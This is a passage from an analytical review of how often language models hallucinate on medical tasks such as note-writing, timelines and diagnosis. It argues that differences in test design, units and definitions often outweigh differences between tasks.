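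The task was close to pure extraction. In the mock consultation the doctor had already made the diagnosis and chosen the treatment, and GPT-4 only had to write them down. The prompt barred it from adding anything absent from the transcript, and one version also barred it from linking a condition to a cause unless the physician had done so. Under those conditions the model rarely invented anything. In one of the 18 set-ups clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

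Doctors rated 84 of the 191 hallucinations (44%) as major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations and wrong negations about 30%.

Major hallucinations were most common in the Plan, the part of a note that lists tests, prescriptions and follow-up. The team's figures are 21% for the Plan, 10.5% for the Assessment, which contains the diagnosis, and 5.2% for the symptoms. These are shares of errors, not error rates, so a long section could rank high because it has more sentences. Still, the order is what the copying argument predicts. A patient states symptoms plainly and a model can transcribe them, but a plan tends to emerge in fragments across a conversation, and a model that has seen many plans can predict what usually comes next.

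*Beyond Literal Summarization* gives examples of this. In its sample consultation, the doctor orders tests for a stomach complaint and stops the patient's ibuprofen but never names a disease. The model's note lists peptic ulcer disease and acid reflux under Assessment and, under Plan, a possible referral to a gastroenterologist, which the doctor had not mentioned. A literal checker flagged all three, while a more lenient one accepted them as sound inference. But most of the errors that remained under the lenient rules were invented past illnesses and unsupported medications, and a patient's history and medications are facts a model should be able to copy.

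The wrong negations are also a problem for the copying argument. According to Asgari and colleagues, they appeared mostly in the Plan and contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. If a doctor says "we'll hold off on antibiotics until the test comes back" and the note says "start antibiotics", the model made the error even though the correct information was in its input.

The 1.47% figure also calls for some caution. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company that makes this kind of tool, and the first two set-ups used prompts from its own product. The company's senior clinicians made the final decision on disputed errors. The average also mixes very different things, including the clinicians' own notes, a set-up that started from a deliberately bad note and another that used a different collection of consultations. The lowest rates come from prompts the team refined over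 repeated trials, largely on the same 25 consultations. The best of these produced one major hallucination in 25 notes, but a prompt tuned on a small set of conversations will usually do worse on new ones.

### Extracting the facts first

One result in the same study counts directly against this view. GPT-4 did much worse when it first broke the transcript into a list of separate facts and then wrote the note from that list than when it used an ordinary structured prompt. If models extract facts well, the two-step method should have worked well, because the second step would have started from an accurate list.

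| Errors in 25 notes | Note written from the transcript | Facts extracted first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 25 |
| Minor hallucinations | 5 | 29 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 188 |

Asgari and colleagues judged the increase too large for the method to be worth a safety assessment. This set-up produced 54 of the study's 191 hallucinations. Without it, the overall rate would be about 1.1%, assuming each set-up contributed a similar number of sentences.

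The number of major omissions nearly doubled when extraction was done as a separate step, which suggests that the list of facts left out things that mattered. If extraction were the easy part, the extra step should have done no harm. A list also strips out context. A model given "no fever" and "fever last week" without the surrounding conversation may combine them wrongly.

A supporter of this view can answer that the second step caused the errors, because GPT-4 wrote the final note from the list and, without the patient's words to copy, filled the gaps with likely details. If so, the experiment shows how much a model depends on having the original text. This explanation is plausible, and the published counts don't show which step introduced each error. But it narrows the claim considerably, because many hospital systems pull facts out of long records before a model writes anything, and the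 copying argument gives no assurance about the accuracy of those systems.

### Invented evidence for a diagnosis

The view also holds that models make more errors when they diagnose. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 67 difficult cases with gastrointestinal symptoms from printed Chinese casebooks. They excluded any they could find online, so models are less likely to have memorised these cases than the published Massachusetts General Hospital ones. Each of seven models received an English translation of every case four times and had to give several possible diagnoses and the most likely one.

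Four physicians in two independent groups compared all 1,876 responses with the records. They counted a response as containing a hallucination if it included any fabricated information about the patient, such as a symptom, examination or drug that the record did not mention. They found hallucinations in 685 responses (36.5%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate at 21.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro the highest at 62.7%. The two groups agreed closely (kappa 0.906), so these figures depend much less on who marked the responses than Kim and colleagues' figures do.

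These rates are surprising because the records were short, averaging 575 tokens, or roughly 400 words, so the models weren't losing track of a huge file. Yang and colleagues observed that the invented details often supported the model's diagnosis, as the *Helicobacter pylori* test did in the earlier example. This is good evidence for one part of the argument, that a model may go beyond the text for evidence once it has to make a case for a disease.

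It is less clear that this makes diagnosis the weaker task. The physicians counted false statements about the record, and these had little to do with whether the diagnosis was right. Models that hallucinated more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46). But for six of the seven models, a response with an invented detail was not significantly more likely to be wrong than one without, and for the seventh, GPT-3.5, the link was weak. Kim and colleagues could cite the same results as evidence that a model can recognise a disease while getting the patient's facts wrong.

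The causes of the wrong diagnoses point in that direction too. Two physicians who classified the errors attributed none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to a lack of medical knowledge. The model had ignored a key clue in 39.1% of its errors and misinterpreted one in 54.7%. GPT-4o had ignored a key clue in 72.9% of its errors. By contrast, five gastroenterologists who reviewed their own mistakes attributed 64.3% to gaps in their knowledge. So the better models often failed at diagnosis because they overlooked something in the text.

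### A final diagnosis and a list of possibilities

"Diagnosis" covers several tasks, and models do much better at some than at others. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, April 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the newest were about a year old by the end of 2026. As each case unfolded, a model chose a differential diagnosis from the patient's history and examination, then chose tests, then gave a final diagnosis and a treatment plan.

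Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, said in a statement titled *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. It also said that every model failed at the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, while the paper says that the failure rate "often" exceeded 80%. Arya Rao, the lead author, said that the models "struggle at the open-ended start of a case, when there isn't much information".

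This loosely fits the copying argument. By the time of the final diagnosis, the case usually contains the decisive test result, and the model only has to recognise what it means. At the start, the model has a few symptoms and must infer the rest. This difference may also help explain why MAI-DxO did well on the hospital cases, since it could keep requesting findings until it had enough.

But the scoring makes the 80% figure look worse than it is. Models had to select every option that applied, and a response failed if it missed a correct option or included an incorrect one. Suppose a question lists eight diseases and a model judges each one correctly 82% of the time. It will get all eight right only about 20% of the time (0.82^8 ≈ 0.20), so it would fail about 80% of such questions despite being right about most of the diseases. A final diagnosis usually has far fewer correct options, so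 full marks are easier to get.

The gap is smaller on the paper's other measure, average accuracy. Rao and colleagues estimate that final-diagnosis questions scored 13 points above questions about tests and that differential questions scored 8 points below them, a difference of 21 points. That is still substantial, and it appeared in almost every model. The team switched off the models' optional reasoning settings and web access, so the results probably understate the accuracy a doctor would see in normal use. Medical students marked the answers, one student per answer.

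The study shows that an open-ended diagnosis is hard for models, but it doesn't show that they invent more when they attempt one.

### Newer models on both kinds of task

In October 2026, Jang, Joshi and Yu tested four newer models with and without a source text in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* The models explained their answers to medical exam questions and to questions about a patient's discharge notes. A judge model split each explanation into single-fact claims and checked them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, an average of 15.3% of claims were hallucinations on the exam questions and 2.8% on the discharge notes. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model, the rates were 29.7% and 14.2%.

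The two rates behind GPT-5.4-mini's apparent fivefold advantage in reading use different definitions of hallucination. On the exam questions, a claim counted as a hallucination if the reference texts contradicted it or could neither support nor refute it. On the discharge notes, a claim counted only if it contradicted the notes or another claim in the same explanation. A made-up detail that contradicted nothing would therefore raise the first rate but not the second.

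A fairer comparison counts only contradictions of a reference. GPT-5.4-mini's rate is then 4.2% on exam questions and between 2.1% and 2.8% on the discharge notes. The rate for the notes is a range because 0.7% of claims were part of an internal contradiction, and some of those may also have contradicted the notes. The advantage for reading falls to a factor of between 1.5 and 2. Exam questions also test general medical knowledge, so this compares reading with factual recall as much as with diagnosis.

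The same paper includes a second task with a supplied text, but the advantage disappears on this task. The models had to find unsupported statements in a summary of a hospital stay and explain what was wrong with them. When several copies of Llama worked together, 36.3% of the claims in their explanations contradicted the supplied text, compared with 14.8% that contradicted the references on exam questions. For groups of Qwen3-32B, the rates were almost equal, at 9.6% and 9.3%. Checking one document against another is harder than answering a question about it, and having the source available evidently doesn't make every reading task easy.

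### Different tasks in different papers

An obvious objection to this case is that it mostly compares one paper's reading task with another paper's diagnostic task. Asgari and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 to diagnose anyone, and neither Yang and colleagues nor Rao and colleagues asked their models to summarise a record. Jang and colleagues used different texts and rules for their two main tasks. Only Shin and colleagues asked the same models both kinds of question about the same documents and marked the answers on the same scale, and their result depends on which questions are counted as factual. The 1.47% for notes is a share of sentences and the 36.5% for diagnoses is a share of whole responses, so one of them must be converted before they can be compared.

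The fairest comparison across papers is probably between two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its hallucination rate peaked at 7.5% of answers to questions about radiology reports, but was almost three times as high, at 21.3% of responses, on the gastrointestinal cases. Both teams counted whole answers and checked them against the text that the model had received. However, the diagnostic responses listed more than five possible diseases on average, which gave the model more chances to invent a detail.

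Kim and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on diagnosis, and their annotators found a hallucination rate of 0% across 20 cases. If the model's true rate on those cases had been 21.3%, the chance of that result would have been less than 1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The two teams gave the same model the same kind of task, yet their results differ by more than the reading and diagnostic results do. That difference must come largely from the cases they chose, the prompts they wrote or the errors they counted.

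## The case that the rate depends on the test more than the task

The two hallucination rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's diagnoses, 0% and 21.3%, are close together compared with the spread of published rates in this field. Rates for medical summaries alone range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries. Across all medical tasks, published rates range from under 1% to almost 90%.

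Error rates vary fortyfold among studies of summaries alone, and the difficulty of summarising can't explain that spread. Some of it must come from differences between models, but on the third view most of it comes from the tests, because researchers count different things in different units and give the models different material. If so, comparing one paper's rate for diagnosis with another's rate for extraction reveals very little about either task.

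### From sentences to notes

Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% is the hallucination rate per sentence in GPT-4's clinic notes. They counted 191 hallucinations in 450 notes of about 29 sentences each, or 0.42 per note. A doctor who signs these notes would probably rather know how many contain at least one. If hallucinations occurred independently across sentences, about 35% of notes would (1 − 0.9853^29 ≈ 0.35).

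Errors probably aren't independent of each other. A model that invents a drug in the medication list may repeat it in the plan, and some prompts produce far more errors than others. One set-up, in which GPT-4 extracted the facts first, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in only 25 notes.

| How the 191 errors fall | Notes with at least one |
| --- | --- |
| Never two in the same note | 42% |
| Independently | 35% |
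| Independently, except that one set-up has 54 | 31% |
| Always in pairs | 19% |
| Packed into as few notes as possible | under 2% |

The third row still averages two very different groups. On the same assumptions, nearly 90% of notes from the worst set-up would contain a hallucination, compared with 28% of the others.

The omission rate of 3.45% is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, while the hallucination rate of 1.47% is a share of the sentences in the notes, which are much shorter. Per note, there were 3.8 omissions and 0.42 hallucinations, a ratio of nine to one, although the ratio of the two percentages is only a little over two to one. If omissions were classed as hallucinations, the same notes would have 4.2 hallucinations each, ten times as many.

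The choice of unit also affects comparisons with doctors. Asgari and colleagues write that their best set-ups made fewer errors than people do, citing an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. Their headline figures count only major errors, such as ten major omissions in 25 notes. With minor omissions included, the two best set-ups left out 3.4 and 2.2 items per note, which is still fewer than four but by a much smaller margin.

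Even when the unit, model and task stayed the same, changing the prompt made a large difference. One prompt, which made GPT-4 fill in a fixed form for each of the patient's problems, produced three hallucinations in 25 notes. The worst prompt produced 54, or 18 times as many.

### A short diagnosis and a long timeline

Suppose a model gets 1.47% of its claims wrong on every task. A diagnosis that makes three claims will contain an error about 4% of the time, and a timeline that makes thirty will contain one about 36% of the time. The model looks eight times worse at timelines if we count the answers that contain an error. Even if it got 5% of its diagnostic claims wrong, only 14% of its diagnoses would contain an error, so diagnosis would still look safer.

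The same arithmetic weakens the contrast between 1.47% for GPT-4's notes and the 36.5% that Yang and colleagues found in diagnostic responses. If each diagnostic response contained 30 statements about the patient, an error rate of 1.5% per statement, about the same as in the notes, would produce the 36.5%. If each contained ten, the rate would have to be 4.4%, three times the rate in the notes.

*A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, a small study of intensive care records, found four hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries and none in those by ChatGPT or Llama 2. The researchers attributed the difference to ChatGPT's and Llama 2's summaries being less comprehensive, so they contained fewer factual statements that could be wrong.

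Rates per answer are still meaningful, because a doctor who relies on a timeline with thirty claims has thirty chances of being misled. The rate per document is the right one for deciding whether a document is safe to sign, while the rate per claim is better for deciding whether a model is less reliable at extracting facts than at diagnosis.

### Three rates for the same 500 answers

How a study defines a hallucination can change the rate as much as the unit it counts does. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, 100 orthodontics questions in May and June 2026. They found hallucinations in 89.8% of the 500 answers when they counted every unsupported element, including any citation they had not verified. The rate fell to 74.2% when they excluded citations they had been unable to check.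 By their own exploratory classification, only 13.0% of the answers contained something that could alter a treatment decision.

The difference between the two higher rates comes from 78 answers that counted as hallucinations only because a request to a citation database failed. These failures were faults in the checking and give no information about the models' accuracy.

The definition also affected how much the models differed. Under the broadest definition, the rates ranged from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama 3.3. Much of that gap reflected how many citations each model gave (3.0 per answer for Claude and 10.8 for Llama) and how many of them existed. For errors that could alter treatment, the rates ranged only from 10% to 16%, and no pair of models differed reliably.

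*Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* describes a test in which a model was given the script of a patient's case and asked 547 questions. It reports no "inappropriately fabricated content", but the model added details that were not in the script in response to 14.4% of the questions. The error rate would be 14.4% if the test counted any added detail as an error, and 0% if it counted only inappropriate fabrications.

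Raters can also agree that an answer is wrong but disagree about whether to call it a hallucination. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, GPT-5 repeatedly recommended giving zoledronic acid, a bone-strengthening drug, on a schedule used for osteoporosis, not cancer. One of the four raters called this a hallucination, and the other three called it incorrect.

### Planted errors

Some of the highest rates come from tests designed to mislead the model. The tester plants a false detail in an otherwise ordinary case to see whether the model accepts it. For the invented patient with the bleeding ulcer, the tester might add "serum dolvertin 41 (normal below 12)" to the blood results, although no such substance exists. The model fails if it explains how high dolvertin points to bleeding.

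Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 fictional cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. They generated 5,400 outputs by running six models on every case under three conditions: ordinary settings, a prompt with a warning, and a setting that minimises randomness. They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

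Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82%. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a one-line warning telling the model that the information might be inaccurate. The warning lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. The abstract says the 50% to 82% range covers all the prompting methods, but it can't include the results with the warning. Reducing the randomness of the models' output made no significant difference.

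*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same kind of test to GPT-5, which accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, a worse result than GPT-4o's. With a one-line warning in the prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%, a third of GPT-4o's. Which of the two models looks safer therefore depends on whether the prompt includes the warning.

These tests measure how readily a model accepts a false premise, a weakness that matters because real records contain mistakes. But they don't show how often a model invents things in ordinary use, because every test case contained a planted error. If one real record in fifty contained a comparable error, a 66% acceptance rate would affect about 1.3% of answers.

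Allaf and Ozcan included an invented element in 45 of their 100 questions. Errors that could alter treatment appeared in 26.7% of the answers to those questions and 1.8% of the answers to the rest. The scoring accounts for part of that gap, because their main category of serious error, a fabricated treatment protocol, could apply only to questions with an invented element.

Planted errors can also make a faithful answer factually wrong. In a later study, described in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, researchers added one false recommendation to real discharge summaries. One summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several of the nine models accepted the advice. A model that gives medical advice should reject that recommendation, but a model asked to list what the summary recommends would be faithful if it repeated it, so the same output could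 pass a test of extraction and fail a test of planted errors.

Other tests plant errors but count more than whether the model accepts them. *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 4,695 dialogues and case reports with traps, defines the hallucination rate as the share of marking criteria that a model fails. One question asks for a tumour's score on an index that does not exist. Two of the three criteria concern the fake index, and the third requires the model to discuss kidney function. A model that correctly rejects the index but doesn't discuss kidney function would have a hallucination rate of 33% on this question without inventing anything.

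Three of the six models in the benchmark did better on dialogues and three did better on case reports. Claude 4 Sonnet failed 16.5% of the criteria on dialogues and 34.6% on case reports, while DeepSeek-R1 failed 45.4% on dialogues and 36.0% on case reports.

Hallucination rates also depend on which questions are chosen. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) reports rates above 74% in widely used models. According to the published version of the paper, 131 of the 260 test prompts had made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate every time. Such a set is useful for finding weaknesses, but its average hallucination rate is bound to be high.

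### Med-HALT's score

Kim and colleagues also used Med-HALT, an older benchmark that Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu introduced in *Med-HALT* (2023). Its full name is the Medical Domain Hallucination Test, but much of it works like a multiple-choice exam. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point.

In one of its tests, every option is wrong except "none of the above". A question about the invented patient might ask which drug probably caused his ulcer and offer paracetamol, omeprazole, amoxicillin or none of the above. The last option is right because the likely cause is ibuprofen. A model that gets 60 of 100 such questions right earns 60 points, loses 10 for the 40 it gets wrong, and averages 0.50 per question.

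If every answer is either right or wrong, this score contains no more information than the percentage correct. A model with accuracy *p* scores *p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or 1.25*p* − 0.25, so the penalty changes the scale but not the ranking of models.

A model that picks paracetamol has made a medical mistake, but it hasn't invented a drug or misquoted a record. A model that chose the right option would also lose no points for inventing a reason. The benchmark's memory tests come closer to measuring invention. In one, the model must supply a medical paper's address in the PubMed database from its title. A made-up address is a fabrication, but remembering addresses has little to do with diagnosing patients or reading their records.

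### What the model has to work with

The input a model receives can matter as much as the scoring. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 180 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans and asked for the most likely diagnosis. Each model received each image twice, once alone and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, for a total of 2,520 assessments. The tests ran from December 2024 to March 2025.

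Two radiologists checked the models' answers for findings that were not in the image and for mistakes about the image type or body part. They found at least one error in 1,875 assessments (74.4%). Gemini 2.0 had the lowest rate at 51.7%, and Perplexity AI had the highest at 82.8%. The models named the right disease 17.3% of the time.

Clinical context reduced the hallucinations, but the paper's figures for the reduction are inconsistent. It reports a rate of 83.5% without context, or 1,026 of 1,260 assessments, but 1,026 is 81.4% of 1,260. The seven models' separate counts total 1,026, so 81.4% is probably right. The rate with context was 67.4%, which makes the fall 14 percentage points, not 16.

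The paper also gives 1,026 as the number of assessments with a fabricated finding. Both counts can be right only if every answer that mistook the type of image or the body part also contained a fabricated finding. But the two refusals in each condition, which the team classed as mistakes about the type of image, can't have contained one. A rate of 83.5% would mean 1,052 assessments, so the percentage may include 26 answers that made such a mistake but fabricated nothing. This discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion that the rate is very high and that context lowers it.

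Another total seems to have left out one model, LLaVA-Med. The text reports that 885 of 1,260 descriptions (70.2%) were plausible for the diagnosis the model had given, but the figures for the seven models add up to 1,003 (79.6%). The difference of 118 is exactly the figure for LLaVA-Med.

The two conditions differed in more than the clinical details. The longer prompt named the type of image, which was one of the things the radiologists were checking the model's answers for. It also asked which finding had led to the diagnosis, which encourages a model to describe something. The 14-point fall is therefore the combined effect of several changes.

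The material given to a model can matter just as much in factual extraction. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* tested five configurations of GPT-5, each with different supporting context, on finding the procedure codes that matched reports of brain tumour operations. The worst produced 105 hallucinated codes and the best produced two. The paper reports 105 hallucinations as 37% in one configuration and 51 as 38% in another, so the percentages must be shares of different totals and are less useful for comparison.

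### One model under different rules

Several of these teams tested GPT-4o, so its results show how far a rate can move when the model stays roughly the same.

| Study | What GPT-4o did | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | Explained laboratory results | 18.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | Diagnosed published cases | 22.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | Wrote timelines of the same cases | 24.6% |
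| Omar and colleagues | Read cases with a planted error, after a warning | 23% |
| Omar and colleagues | Read cases with a planted error, no warning | 53% |
| von der Stück and colleagues | Diagnosed from an image with clinical context | 61.1% |
| von der Stück and colleagues | Diagnosed from an image alone | 84.4% |
| Allaf and Ozcan | Answered orthodontic questions, uncheckable citations excluded | 78% |
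| Allaf and Ozcan | Answered orthodontic questions, uncheckable citations included | 96% |

Pairs of rows from the same study are better evidence for the third view than the full range, which is misleading because the tasks change along with the tests and OpenAI updated GPT-4o over this period. Adding a warning lowered the rate by 30 points, adding clinical context lowered it by 23, and excluding uncheckable citations lowered it by 18. In Kim and colleagues' study, changing the task never changed the rate by more than six points.

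### A difference that survives the same scoring

The hardest result to explain under the third view is the gap between accuracy on terminology (98.1%) and on diagnostic confidence (82.3%) in Shin and colleagues' study of radiology reports. The definition and source stayed the same throughout, so differences in them can't explain the gap.

A defender of the third view might say that Shin and colleagues counted whole answers, and that explaining how certain a diagnosis is takes more claims than defining a word. For length to explain the whole gap at a constant error rate per claim, the answers about confidence would need about ten times as many claims as the definitions. For Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, they would need four to six times as many, which is less far-fetched. Length may therefore account for much of the difference in the better models, but probably not for all of it in GPT-4o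 mini.

The task probably does affect the error rate, contrary to the strong version of the third view. There is good support for the weaker version, that differences between tests are usually large enough to hide or reverse the task's effect. These differences make most comparisons between papers unreliable.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would test the same models on the same cases and apply the same definition of hallucination to both tasks. The cases should be unpublished or newer than the models' training data. Each model would receive the full record and produce a timeline of events and a diagnosis with reasons. Because prompts matter so much, the researchers should try several wordings of each request and report all the results.

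*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* comes close to part of this design. It tested seven models on both diagnosis and medical record analysis, and DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o did best on both. But a fair comparison would also have to examine the models' intermediate output.

To do that, the researchers would split every output into single, checkable claims. "Started ibuprofen on 3 May and had black stools on 27 May" contains two. Doctors would then mark each claim about the patient as supported by the record, contradicted by it or absent from it. Separately, they would judge whether the proposed disease was reasonable on the available evidence, and count omissions against a list of important facts they had drawn up before seeing any output.

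The doctors should see the claims in shuffled order, without knowing which task produced them. Otherwise, a doctor who expects many errors in timelines may look harder for them. At least two doctors should mark each claim, so that the researchers can report how often the doctors agree.

A model can lower its error rate per claim by padding an answer with facts that are hard to get wrong, such as the patient's age and sex. Researchers who count errors by claim should therefore also report the number of claims per answer, the share of answers with at least one error, and the number of major errors per case.

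The study would have to be much larger than Kim and colleagues' 20 cases. Distinguishing an error rate of 1.5% from one of 3% takes roughly 1,500 independent claims per task. Errors tend to occur together in claims about the same patient, so those claims provide less information than the same number about different patients. With 20 claims per case and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the study would need 2.9 times as many claims, or about 220 cases. Using the same cases for both tasks would probably reduce that number somewhat.

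The results of such a study would differ under each of the three views. If Kim and colleagues are right, the timelines will contain many false claims, and few of the proposed diseases will be unreasonable. If copying is the easier job, the timelines will be nearly clean, and most of the false claims will appear in the reasons given for the diagnoses. If the test matters more than the task, the two rates will be close together, and rewording the prompts will change them more than switching tasks will.

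## Why a model can name the disease and still misread the record

A model that reads every fact with the same reliability can still do much better at diagnosis than at timelines. The size of the gap depends on how much the diagnostic clues overlap.

### Three clues and one date

Suppose a doctor has narrowed the invented patient's diagnosis to a bleeding ulcer or bleeding varices, and considers them equally likely before weighing the clues. The black stools and raised urea don't help distinguish them, because both conditions cause bleeding high in the gut. The other clues do, and we can use made-up ratios to show how. Say daily ibuprofen is four times as common in patients with a bleeding ulcer as in patients with varices, pain that is worse at night is three times as common, and drinking no alcohol is twice as common. If the clues are independent, the doctor can multiply the ratios to get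 odds of 24 to 1 in favour of an ulcer.

Suppose the model misreads a clue so badly that it counts just as strongly for varices. The clue's ratio then divides the odds instead of multiplying them.

| What the model misreads | Odds, ulcer to varices | Chance of an ulcer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 24 to 1 | 96% |
| Alcohol | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Night pain | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| Ibuprofen | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
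| Ibuprofen and night pain | 1 to 6 | 14% |

The ulcer remains the top diagnosis if the model misreads any one clue, but not if it misreads two or more. If the model misreads each clue 10% of the time, independently, it will get at least one of the three facts wrong in 27% of cases but the disease wrong in only 3%. Its reading accuracy is the same for both tasks, so a ranking like Kim and colleagues' does not require any special weakness with details.

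The date the man started ibuprofen has no such protection, and neither does the side of the body. If a record mentions a left knee once and the model writes "right", the sentence reads just as well. Doses are slightly safer, since a model can learn from medical texts that 40 g of ibuprofen is absurd, but it can't learn from them whether this man takes 200 mg or 400 mg.

The protection disappears if one clue dominates. If the ratio for ibuprofen were 20 and the other two were 2 each, the model would get the disease right exactly when it read the ibuprofen correctly. Its accuracy would then be 90%, no better than for a date. The protection also depends on the errors being independent. A model that settles on a disease early may misread the remaining clues to fit it, so one mistake leads to others.

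### A diagnosis inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers who study the internal workings of language models reported a diagnosis of this kind in their online publication, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They described a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model answered "visual disturbances", a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that raises blood pressure.

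The researchers can identify "features", patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to concepts, and trace how some features activate others. Together, the features for the patient's symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, although the word wasn't in the request. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those other diseases.

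So several findings contributed to one diagnosis, as the redundancy argument requires. But the pregnancy counted by far the most, followed by the blood pressure, and the rest counted for little. A model that misread the liver enzymes would probably still have diagnosed pre-eclampsia, while one that missed the pregnancy might not have.

This was a single case with textbook symptoms, and the researchers' other examples were less clear. In one, a woman had a sudden severe headache at the gym, and the model's features for meningitis were active even though meningitis was unlikely. In another, a man had swollen ankles and was short of breath. The model suggested asking about chest pain, which is a good question, but the researchers could not tell whether it had compared the possible diseases. They concluded that the model seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound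 than others.

### A cough that began before the drug

Enalapril, a drug for high blood pressure, belongs to a class called ACE inhibitors, which often cause a dry cough. Peter Farag, an internal medicine physician who runs clinical trials, wrote a short case that uses this association as a trap. A woman with asthma and recent weight gain started coughing two months ago. At a later routine check-up, she forgot to mention the cough, and the doctor happened to find high blood pressure and prescribed enalapril. Farag told each model to act as a lung specialist, work out what triggered the cough, and ask questions until it was confident.

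Enalapril can't have caused the cough, because the patient was already coughing when she got the prescription. Farag's answer is silent reflux, in which stomach contents reach the throat without causing heartburn. He expected the models to rule out the drug and then miss the reflux.

*The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) reports that Farag gave the case to eight models in September 2025, and all eight attributed the cough to enalapril without first asking any questions. Some did not change their answer even when Farag told them to write out a timeline and argue the opposing case. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly concluded that "the cough began before she ever took the first dose" but still attributed it to the drug. Some models advised stopping the enalapril, which could leave the patient's blood pressure untreated while the cough continued.

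Farag repeated the test in March 2026 with 13 models, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time, a test version of Grok 4.20 was right some of the time, and the other eleven always failed.

The models' training text contains many passages in which a patient takes an ACE inhibitor, develops a cough and stops the drug, so "side effect" is a very likely continuation of a request that mentions both enalapril and a cough. The evidence against a side effect is one short clause, in which the patient forgets to mention the cough. The case gives no date for the check-up, so a reader has to infer from that clause that the cough came first.

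In the earlier example's arithmetic, the order of events should multiply the odds that enalapril was the cause by zero, since a cause can't come after its effect. The models gave the order too little weight or none. This can happen without any misreading, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got the order right but didn't use it.

In Grok 4.20, several copies of the model debate an answer. According to Farag, it succeeded when one copy checked the timeline, which usually happened only in longer debates. Polevikov reports 40 runs, with success rates of 2.5% for debates under 33 seconds and 97.5% for longer ones. These can't be success rates for two groups within the 40 runs, because 2.5% of any group smaller than 40 is less than one run. Perhaps the 33-second cut-off predicted the result correctly in 39 of the 40.

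This was an informal test of one case designed to mislead, and Polevikov doesn't say how many times Farag ran most of the other models. Farag's preferred answer is debatable, because asthma can also cause a cough. But blaming enalapril is wrong either way, and a mistake this basic in 11 of 13 models is hard to dismiss.

### When one finding decides the case

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same weakness with 5,383 pairs of cases across 49 diseases. The name refers to the Einstellung effect, the habit of sticking to a familiar solution when it no longer fits. The first case in each pair is a typical presentation of a disease. The second keeps most of the text but replaces the findings that distinguish the disease from its closest rival, so the rival becomes the correct diagnosis. For the invented patient, the second case might replace the ibuprofen and night pain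 with cirrhosis and an enlarged spleen, changing the correct diagnosis from an ulcer to varices. A model shows the effect if it diagnoses the first case correctly but gives the same diagnosis for the second.

The team started with 226,814 synthetic patients from DDXPlus, a public dataset, and kept those for whom the correct disease and its main rival had almost equal probabilities. A language model rewrote the decisive findings to create a second version of each case that was meant to point to the rival. Three other models then judged each pair, and at least two had to agree that the second version did so. Four physicians checked a sample of 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% valid.

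Chen and colleagues tested 17 models and model-based systems. The strongest models did well on the typical cases but fell into the trap often enough for the team to call their rates severe. In over 35% of GPT-5's errors, the model ignored the decisive finding completely. In 43% it mentioned the finding but analysed it too little, and in 22% it explained the finding away. (The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the cases in which GPT-5 acknowledged the finding. Since the three add up to 100%, they are more likely shares of all its errors.)

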